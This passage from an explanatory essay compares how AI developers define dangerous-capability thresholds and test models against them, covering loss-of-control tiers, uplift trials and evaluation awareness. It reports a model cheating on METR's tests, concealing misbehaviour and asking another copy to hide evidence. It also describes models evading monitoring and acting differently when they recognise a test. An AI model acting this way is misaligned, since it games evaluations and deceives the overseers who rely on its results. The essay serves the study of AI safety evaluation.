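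Google DeepMind also has a cyber level, for models that help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. Anthropic has none, and gives no reason specific to cyberattacks. It says only that its policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that its usage rules and other research deal with further concerns. Perhaps Anthropic does not expect cyberattacks alone to destabilise the whole world, which is roughly what its definition of catastrophic risk requires. That would be a defensible reason, but the company has not given it. Without a cyber level, the thresholds also don't cover everything Anthropic regards as dangerous, since it restricts Mythos partly to limit who can use the model's hacking skills.

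Manipulation has even less coverage. Google DeepMind defines one exploratory level, for a model that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI lists the risk but sets no tiers for it, because it expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release. Anthropic has no threshold for manipulation.

### Automated AI research

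Anthropic's fourth threshold covers systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in any field where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the global balance of power. Its examples include energy, robotics and weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, partly because that work suits current models and partly because it is easier to assess. The test would therefore not detect a model that met the threshold in weapons research but was mediocre at AI research.

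Anthropic considers the threshold met if either of two conditions holds. One is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the baseline rate. It has to be double both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI.
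- It is plausible that the automation of research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that continuing the trend would probably lead to still greater acceleration.

Anthropic illustrates doubling with an ordinary year in which developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, not 18. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough to achieve this, since doubling the input to research does not necessarily double the output. Anthropic (2026) added this distinction to the policy after readers pointed out that an earlier wording could have meant either doubled productivity or doubled progress.

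Anthropic's threshold requires that progress actually speed up. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, and the tools brought it back to the old pace. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress from what it would have been without them, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because it reasons that whatever was slowing progress might continue to cancel out the help from AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

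Because the first part of the test uses the word "expects", Anthropic could declare in November 2026 that it had met the threshold based on models it had not yet built. Zinner reports that in an earlier amendment to its stock-market filing, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

OpenAI's Critical level is much further away by one measure. OpenAI gives two signs that a model can recursively improve itself. The leading indicator is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The lagging indicator is progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in four weeks, which implies about twenty weeks in 2024.

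If AI tripled a company's rate of progress, the company could be well past Anthropic's line and still short of OpenAI's lagging indicator. With the ordinary ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, five times that rate of progress for a full year would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000 times. The lagging indicator would also come very late, because if OpenAI needed three months to confirm that a new generation was appearing every four weeks, it would have built about three generations by then. The leading indicator could give earlier warning, but OpenAI does not define how good a "superhuman" research scientist must be.

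The High threshold is much lower. A model reaches it when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI regards this as a sign that self-improvement may be starting to accelerate.

Google DeepMind has separate levels for acceleration and automation. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use has substantially sped up AI progress compared with historical rates. It reaches the automation level if it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially", so it has more freedom than Anthropic to decide when a model has reached the acceleration level.

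### Loss of control

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems depends on how people use a model as well as on what it can do. It applies when people rely heavily on a model that has extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity to pursue goals on its own and conceal what it is doing. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. A model that is below the threshold when it answers customers' questions might therefore cross it if used to review the code that trains its successor.

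The threshold is fairly easy to cross because a moderate capacity is enough, the sabotage need only be plausible, and nobody has to show that the system is inclined to do it. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside major AI companies and later, perhaps, in governments.

OpenAI's compliance document has the most detailed scale for this danger. OpenAI grades a model by its autonomy, its ability to deceive and its potential to act without permission:

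- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks with many steps but does not approach an expert human. It shows basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and deceives only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting. For example, it may subtly underperform on a test if someone tells it to.
- **Tier 2:** The model has roughly the impact of an expert carrying out complex, sustained work. It can reliably evade many methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before it answers). It can insert hidden flaws into software that survive expert review.
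- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. It is stealthy enough that people who monitor it and its chain of thought cannot reliably detect an escape from human control or rule one out. It can also gain resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it.

Each tier combines competence with stealth, but the two may develop at different rates. A model that outperformed leading experts but hid its intentions poorly would meet the competence requirement of Tier 3 and perhaps only Tier 1 for stealth. OpenAI does not explain how it would classify such a model. A sensible rule would be to classify it by stealth when the concern is undetected sabotage, and by competence when the concern is the damage it could do after people noticed.

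The tiers also classify models by what they can do, regardless of what they are inclined to do. Two models could both be in Tier 3 even if one had tried to escape and the other never had. This is defensible, because a developer that cannot detect evasion cannot be confident about a model's inclinations either. But the tier alone is a poor guide to how likely a loss of control is.

OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for self-improvement, but none of the three descriptions mentions AI research. The actual tests for self-improvement are the High and Critical levels in the Preparedness Framework.

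That framework has no level for loss of control. It divides the danger among its Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but does not grade. One of them, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers a model that can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources to keep itself running and commit crimes that add up to severe harm. This is the ability in the framework that most resembles an escape from human control, but it has no threshold because OpenAI considers the threat models too immature. If the category proves serious, OpenAI plans to make it a Tracked Category.

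Google DeepMind has two levels for what it calls instrumental reasoning, a model's ability to work out that deception or resistance would serve its goals. A model reaches the first level when it has enough awareness of its situation and enough skill at evading basic oversight that Google DeepMind could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It reaches the second when this remains true even if people monitor its relevant outputs, including its written reasoning.

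Its second level and OpenAI's Tier 3 are close in meaning. Both depend on what overseers can no longer establish, so a model's level depends partly on how good the monitoring is. A much better monitor could move a Tier 3 model down a level without any change to the model. A model could also move up without becoming more capable, if it stopped writing out its reasoning in a form people could read. That makes sense for a company deciding how far to trust its own controls, but it makes the level less useful as a description of the model itself.

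### Outcomes and test scores

Some developers have graded models by something other than their capabilities. In its framework of February 2025, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons, and graded a model by how much it would help bring one about. A model was Critical if it would uniquely enable a scenario that could produce such an outcome and Meta could not mitigate the risk in the planned release. It was High if it would give significant help towards such a scenario but not enable it. Because a Critical model had to enable the scenario uniquely, a model's level depended on what else was available, and could fall if a competitor released an equally dangerous model. The framework had no level for loss of control.

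In August 2025 xAI published criteria based on how its models behave in tests. It aimed for its models to answer fewer than one in 20 requests for restricted information about dangerous subjects. For loss of control, it aimed for a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it believes. These criteria are clear and anyone with access can check them, but they reveal little about how dangerous a model is. A model that lied in 40% of MASK's tests would meet the second criterion, as would an honest model skilled enough to take over a data centre.

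| Developer | Domain | Level nearest to existential harm | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons | Novel weapons production | Replaces a scarce specialist in a well-funded team making a new weapon, with effects like COVID-19 or worse |
| Anthropic | Loss of control | Misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Could plausibly commit sabotage that permanently raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
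| Anthropic | AI research | Automated R&D | Could replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles largely because of automation |
| OpenAI | Chemical and biological weapons | Critical | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological one unaided |
| OpenAI | Cyberattack | Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems unaided, or runs new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
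| OpenAI | AI research | Critical | Superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the 2024 time |
| OpenAI | Loss of control | Tier 3 (exploratory) | Outperforms top experts, and monitoring cannot rule out escape from human control |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Loss of control | Instrumental reasoning, second level (exploratory) | Could undermine human control even while people monitor its outputs |
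| Google DeepMind, 2025 | AI research | Automation level | Does all the work of any Google team improving AI, at comparable cost |
| Meta, 2025 | Weapons and cyberattack | Critical | Uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario that Meta cannot mitigate |

### Which levels reach existential harm

None of these levels requires a model to be able to end humanity or take permanent control of its future. The loss-of-control levels come closest, because losing control of a model would be an existential harm if the loss became permanent and spread far enough. The closest example is OpenAI's model that gains resources despite active countermeasures, since people are trying to stop it and failing. Even so, a Tier 3 model might escape one company's control, run for a month on rented computers and then lose access to them. Whether an escape became existential would depend on how much the model could acquire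 and whether people could still shut down the machines it ran on.

Anthropic's misalignment threshold mentions irreversibility but describes only a possible step toward catastrophe. Anthropic explains that irreversible sabotage in this context would generally mean sabotage that nobody notices. A hidden flaw in a successor's training could be irreversible in that sense while humanity remained fully in charge for years, with catastrophe coming later, if at all. Anthropic's risk report for August 2026 accordingly assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately. Anthropic judges that safeguards would probably mitigate catastrophic harm from both when the cause is misalignment it already knows about.

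Anthropic's and OpenAI's weapons levels do not separate models that pose an existential threat from models that could contribute to smaller catastrophes. A model that could help make another COVID-19, which killed well under 1% of humanity, would cross Anthropic's threshold, and so would a model that could help make a pathogen capable of killing nearly everyone.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives a reason to worry less about misuse in general. If a company runs a model on its own computers, people will probably discover small attacks before large ones, and the company can then withdraw the model. The argument is fairly persuasive for cyberattacks, which are frequent and vary greatly in size. It is weaker for biology, where the first successful attack could start a pandemic, and it does not apply to a model whose weights someone has stolen or published.

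The cyber and research levels describe steps towards other dangers. For someone who expects advanced AI soon, the research level may be the most informative, since reaching it affects how soon models will reach the other levels.

The top levels also have no upper limit. Once a model outperforms the best human experts, OpenAI's tiers don't show how much further ahead its successors are. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would need to measure that gap to enforce such a limit.

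## Testing a model against a threshold

Because nobody can safely try most of what these levels describe, developers test substitutes, such as exam questions or harmless laboratory work, and use the results to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. Failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. If nobody can make a weapon without first solving some easier problem, a model that fails at that problem is probably below the threshold, while a model that solves it has overcome only one obstacle of many. OpenAI accepts that some of its own automated tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't establish that it has. It therefore makes sense to start with cheap tests that might show the model is below the threshold, and to pay for better ones only if it does too well to be ruled out.

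### Cheap screening

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for developers whose models are well behind the best. It lets a developer skip the expensive tests as long as three conditions hold:

- The model scores below the leading models of early 2024 on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks.
- It scores far below both those models and human experts on cheap benchmarks in dangerous fields.
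- The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

METR leaves the cut-off scores blank but gives reference points. On ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test about laboratory procedures, human experts score 79%, OpenAI's o1-preview 73.1% and the older GPT-4o 57.4%. A cautious developer might choose a cut-off of 45%, and a model that scored 40% would then need no further biological testing.

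Screening measures general competence and a little specialist knowledge. It relies on the assumption that a model mediocre at everything else will not be excellent at weapons. Specialised training breaks that assumption, so METR includes the third condition. A model trained mainly on genetic sequences might fail a general knowledge test and still be dangerous.

A low score can rule out a capability, but a high score only means that the developer has to do more work, which under METR's template means running the full tests. The developer repeats these tests whenever a new model has at least four times the effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) of the last one tested. It also repeats them at least every six months, because people keep finding ways to get more capability out of existing models.

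### Benchmarks and their ceiling

Frontier developers use harder benchmarks aimed at particular thresholds. These tests are cheap to repeat and use the same questions for every model. But they measure only the model's answers, not whether a person could understand the advice, obtain the materials and carry out the work.

Until recently, that limitation mattered little, because models did worse than human experts on biology benchmarks and companies could use the low scores to help rule out danger. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Models now beat experts on most such tests. Writing for METR (2026), one of the researchers behind a large laboratory trial concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess the risk.

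A developer learns very little from a benchmark once a model answers nearly every question correctly. The high score cannot rule out the capability being tested, but it is not enough to show that the model has it. Two such models will also get nearly the same score, even if one is far more capable. A harder benchmark can distinguish them for a while, but models seem to beat most new benchmarks within months.

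### Getting a model to do its best

A test score is only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model can fail either because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to bring the score closer to the model's full ability.

The simplest method is to change how the testers ask, either by letting the model reason at length before it answers or by asking the same question many times and taking the most common answer. Repetition is especially useful to an attacker who can tell which attempt worked, as a hacker often can. If a model breaks into a practice system on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts (1 − 0.9³²). A company that reported only the 10% would make the model look much safer than it is.

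Tools can raise the score further. A model that can only write text may fail at a programming task that it would complete if it could run its code, read the errors and try again. Under METR's template, developers try several setups, including groups of models working together, and check the transcripts for simple failures that better software would fix.

Further training can reveal abilities that a model's refusals hide. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and testers can mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) scored refusals as zero on one set of virology problems. That is a fair measure of the help a user would get, but it may understate the model's abilities. To measure those abilities, testers can fine-tune the model (train it a little more on selected examples) until it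 stops refusing, and can even train it to attempt the harmful task.

METR counts a task as beyond a model only if the model still fails after the kind of effort that a malicious actor with its full weights and code might make. This standard is stricter than necessary for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, where outsiders cannot retrain it freely, unless someone steals the weights. That risk makes the standard sensible for the most dangerous abilities.

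Of the twelve companies covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine say when or how often they will run their tests, but only seven commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities. xAI and the coding company Magic are not among the seven, although both rely on benchmark scores more heavily than most of the others. This is a problem because, if a score decides when safeguards apply, a company can delay them by making little effort to bring out what its model can do.

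### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and judge whether that help would work. OpenAI uses their findings to check the results of its automated tests. Experts can ask follow-up questions, notice a mistake that would ruin a plan, and investigate dangers that nobody thought to put in a benchmark.

Red-teaming is better at showing that a model has an ability than at showing that it lacks one. A virologist who gets a correct solution to a hard problem from the model has shown that it can provide one. Her failure to get anything useful in two days wouldn't show that it can't, because someone else might succeed on the third day.

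Even a clear success in red-teaming may not settle how to classify a model. The lower weapons thresholds concern people with basic training, whereas a virologist knows what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. Her success shows that the model contains the knowledge, but a student might not be able to extract or use it. Red-teaming fits the higher thresholds better because they concern help for experts, but the experts would have to judge designs for new agents without making them. Zhang and colleagues warn that even experts are starting to lose the ability to evaluate models' performance reliably, which would weaken red-teaming just as it becomes more important.

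### Trials with people

A controlled trial comes closest to measuring uplift directly. Researchers give one group access to a model and a similar group access to only the internet, then compare how well the two groups do.

Anthropic has run several tests of how much Claude helps people with biological tasks. According to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), the company found no evidence in 2024 that Claude improved people's performance on basic biological procedures. In a later trial, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Those who used the Claude 4 models without the usual protections, especially Claude Opus 4, scored higher than those with only the internet and made fewer errors that the expert graders considered important. An attacker would still need materials, practical skill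 and persistence to carry out such a plan.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of practical skill. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 used only the internet. Nobody taught either group the techniques, and the assessors did not know which group had done the work.

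The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned for a large difference, and the subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) in a companion survey had expected one.

| | Completed with internet only | Completed with models |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in the trial's design | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
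| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The group with models did slightly worse, but a difference of one person is no evidence that models hinder people and poor evidence that they do not help. So few people finished that, if models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks, using an analysis they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that models make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models succeeded.

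This is useful evidence against a very large effect, such as a tenfold increase, for these novices and these models. But it can't show whether a model stays within a much smaller limit. In the earlier example with 20 attackers, the regulator could allow a model to multiply their chances by at most 1.5, and the interval runs from a reduction in the novices' success to an increase well over that limit. The trial also measured success at separate laboratory tasks, so someone would still have to estimate what the results meant for a complete attack.

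The panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* predicted that the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only a judgement, but it shows that even people who take both uplift and risk seriously can expect risk to rise by a much smaller factor than uplift.

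### Hands or bad advice?

Models helped much more in tasks on a computer. Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems from eight sets of tests and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use models.

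Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and another 47 did the programming tasks, usually one each. But the effect is large enough that the small group sizes are unlikely to explain it.

A natural explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on *tacit knowledge*, the know-how people pick up by doing a task or watching someone else do it. Hong and colleagues found some support for this. Both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

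*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans in November 2026, offers another explanation. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. They also found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice.

The reason the novices failed matters for classification. If they lacked practical skill, better models may not help them much more, but if they had bad advice, uplift could rise quickly as the advice improves. The new analysis makes bad advice a more plausible explanation than it was, but it doesn't show that novices with better advice would have succeeded, because correct instructions can still be hard to follow. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, also warns biosecurity professionals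 against relying too much on attackers' inexperience in the laboratory.

Users may also get better at working with models. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with access to a model never uploaded an image, so they never asked a model to look at their results. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outperformed novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using the models to their full capability.

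A trial's result also depends on who takes part. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. Anthropic's and OpenAI's lower thresholds concern people with that sort of background. Half the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological fields, but most had very little experience, so the trial may understate the uplift for such people.

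### Results that arrive late

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. Companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. A result about mid-2025 models is weak evidence of whether a late-2026 model is below a threshold, especially if bad advice partly caused the low uplift.

The METR post puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, similar to that of leading biology benchmarks, and argues that skilled staff are harder to find than the money. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year. A company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, so it cannot wait for a trial of each one. The post proposes running trials about twice a year, with several models in each, to check what the benchmark scores mean. Companies would still run the benchmarks on every model.

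This is a good compromise for a model that a company can restrict later. If a trial finds a problem after four months, the company will have accepted extra risk in the meantime, but it can still strengthen its filters. It cannot do that once it has published the weights. Testing the thresholds for new weapons would also require teams of experts as well as novices, and researchers would have to define success in work that nobody has done before while keeping the experiment safe.

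A trial can provide good evidence that a model is above a threshold if the uplift is large and the tasks resemble the dangerous ones. It can provide good evidence that a model is below the threshold only if enough people take part and the version tested is still the one in use when the results arrive.

### Outside evaluation

Some companies also invite outsiders to test their models. Anthropic works with American and British government institutes, and OpenAI includes third-party evaluations in the evidence it considers. Outsiders mostly use the same kinds of tests as developers, but they have less reason to want a particular answer and may notice problems the developer missed.

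In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day. The measure covers autonomous technical work, which matters most for automated AI research and loss of control.

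METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. Sol sometimes exploited flaws in the test environment, for example to find the expected answer, instead of solving a task as intended. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the result in two other ways.

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
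|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measurement.

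There are reasonable arguments for more than one way of scoring a model that steals the answer. The model has not shown that it can do the work, so counting the theft as a success would exaggerate its skill as a researcher. But counting it as a failure may understate that skill, because the model might have solved the problem honestly without the shortcut. Finding the shortcut can also take a different ability, one that matters for loss of control, and a single number cannot represent both.

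The test is also limited by the length of its tasks. If the longest ones take a person about a day, METR can only reach an estimate of 71 or 270 hours by extending a curve far beyond the data. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating made this problem worse, because it left METR with no results for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. This was a sensible use of the evidence, but the outside evaluation depended partly on the developer's own results. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced concerns about Astra.

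OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR understood this as a check for confidential information and says the review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

### Models that recognise a test

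All these methods assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. Models are increasingly able to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of 746 conversations, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether each conversation was an evaluation.

Each model's score measures how well it ranked test transcripts above real ones. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model did best.

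These scores probably overstate how often a model notices a test during ordinary work, because the researchers asked it directly. The scores also depend on the choice of transcripts. Whichever model was judging, it tended to rate conversations written by Claude as closer to real use. Among real-use transcripts, the model that wrote the transcript explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements. However, Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly, and a model that concealed what it had noticed would score too low.

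A model's awareness of being tested can also grow during training. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% over its training. Such remarks are an imperfect measure of awareness, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

A model that notices it is being tested does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models from seven families, treats whether a model notices a test and whether noticing changes its behavior as separate questions. It warns that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead if they do not specify which kind of awareness was measured.

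Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, provide direct evidence that awareness of being tested sometimes affects a model's behaviour. According to the summary in *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), models acted covertly more often when the researchers suppressed their reasoning about their situation, and less often when the researchers introduced the thought of being tested. Some of the good behaviour that testers observe may therefore depend on the model knowing that it is being tested.

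A model's ability to recognise tests is a smaller problem for tests of weapons knowledge than for tests of how the model is inclined to behave. To get a misleadingly low score on a knowledge test, a model would have to recognise the test and then deliberately do badly. A high score would still be good evidence of what it knows. A model that recognises a behaviour test only has to behave well to get a misleading result.

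Testing for Tier 3, OpenAI's top tier for loss of control, is also difficult because a Tier 3 model can evade monitoring. If such a model also tended to hide its abilities, it could look like a Tier 1 model in tests. A low result rules out Tier 3 only if testers have another reason to believe the model showed its full abilities.

METR took some comfort from how openly Sol misbehaved. Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI's monitoring caught incidents inside the company, which suggested to METR that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. METR could become more worried if future models appear much better behaved, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary test before release could not establish whether they had, because evaluators would need deep access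 to the company's internal systems.

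## Assigning a level when the tests do not settle it

A developer has to choose a level for a model before releasing it, even if the test results conflict or the model may have hidden some of its abilities. Since 2025, leading companies have often dealt with such cases by treating the model as above the threshold unless they can show that it is below. This practice, called *precautionary classification*, is sensible when missing a dangerous model would do far more harm than restricting a harmless one, but it also makes a level harder to interpret.

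### Who decides

At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. For Astra's release, the group worked from an internal report on safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises that report publicly, without details that could help attackers. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with the company's policy, make the decision.

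Both arrangements leave the final decision to people inside a company that earns money from the model. Anthropic has some checks that could expose a badly reasoned decision. According to Williams and Freund, staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and a third party reviews each year whether the company has kept its main procedural commitments. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the risk report must be approved by both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. According to Anthropic's log of policy changes, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report since April 2026.

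### How "cannot rule out" became a reason

Low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities are better evidence of safety than high scores are of danger. As models improve, developers therefore lose the ability to show that a model is safe well before they can show that it is dangerous. In between, the evidence supports neither conclusion, and the level depends on who has the burden of proof.

Anthropic's policy placed the burden of proof on the claim that a model was below the threshold. Under the version in force in May 2025, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The policy also allowed the company to use stronger protections without being sure that a model needed them. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its August 2026 announcement about Astra.

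A calculation with invented numbers shows why a developer might restrict a model that has passed its test. Suppose that, before testing, the developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has crossed a threshold. The test misses 10% of models that have crossed the threshold and correctly clears 95% of those that have not.

Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would have crossed the threshold and 800 would not. The test would wrongly clear 20 of the 200 and correctly clear 760 of the 800. Of the 780 models with a "below" result, 20 would actually be above the threshold, or 2.6%. If the test missed half the models that had crossed, 100 of the 860 models with a "below" result would be above the threshold, or 11.6%.

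Whether 2.6% is low enough depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose wrongly clearing a model is 100 times as bad as wrongly restricting one. If *p* is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, clearing it has an expected loss of 100*p* and restricting it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. The developer should restrict any model with a higher chance than that, including the one that passed the better test.

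| Chance before the test | Share of crossed models the test misses | Chance after a "below" result | Restrict if a wrong clearance costs 100 times as much? | Restrict if it costs 10 times as much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 11.6% | yes | yes |
| 20% | 10% | 2.6% | yes | no |
| 20% | 3% | 0.8% | no | no |
| 5% | 10% | 0.6% | no | no |

The starting estimate matters as much as the quality of the test. A developer can reasonably start at 5% or lower for a model much weaker than others it has already cleared. It should start higher for its most capable model yet, so a test result that cleared last year's model may not be enough to clear this year's.

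A second, independent test that also misses 10% would reduce the chance from 2.6% to about 0.3%, but a model that hid its abilities from the first test would probably hide them from the second.

The calculation depends on numbers that developers don't have. To measure how often a test misses dangerous models, testers would need a collection of models known to have crossed the threshold, and no such collection exists for the worst dangers. The starting estimate and the relative weight given to each kind of error are both judgements. The calculation is still useful because it shows that "our tests found it below the threshold" is an incomplete reason for clearing a model.

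### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, without having determined that the model needed them. A model needed them if it reached an earlier version of Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, which then also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic based its decision mostly on biology, and compared Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released with it.

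| Test | Anthropic's cut-offs | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial: score relative to people with only the internet | up to 2.8 times acceptable; 5 times or more a significant added risk | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| First long virology task | below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 83% | 55% |
| Second long virology task | below 50% rules out; above 80% rules in | 72% | 63.5% |
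| Questions about biological weapons answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |

In the planning trial, Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, but Anthropic decided that the result was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. The groups had only eight to ten people each, and their average scores were 25% with the internet and 63% with Opus 4. If the internet group had averaged 22.5%, the ratio would have reached the limit.

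The other evidence was mixed. Outside specialists thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, but found that it still made critical errors. All the participants in the planning trial made mistakes serious enough to ruin their plans. Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic considered the grading unreliable.

Anthropic was less strict with Sonnet 4. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule required additional evaluation. The company cleared the model partly because it scored below the rule-in cut-off, which is a weaker standard than scoring below the rule-out cut-off. The outside specialists' findings also supported the decision, as they found Sonnet 4 about as capable as the previous model and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The different treatment of the two models shows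 that Anthropic based "cannot rule out" on a judgement of all the evidence and did not apply its cut-offs mechanically.

Anthropic also had a practical reason for caution. Using ASL-3 protections on Opus 4 gave it a chance to improve them before they became essential. It had expected that a model released soon after Claude Sonnet 3.7 might need them, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing them before any of its models required them. Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

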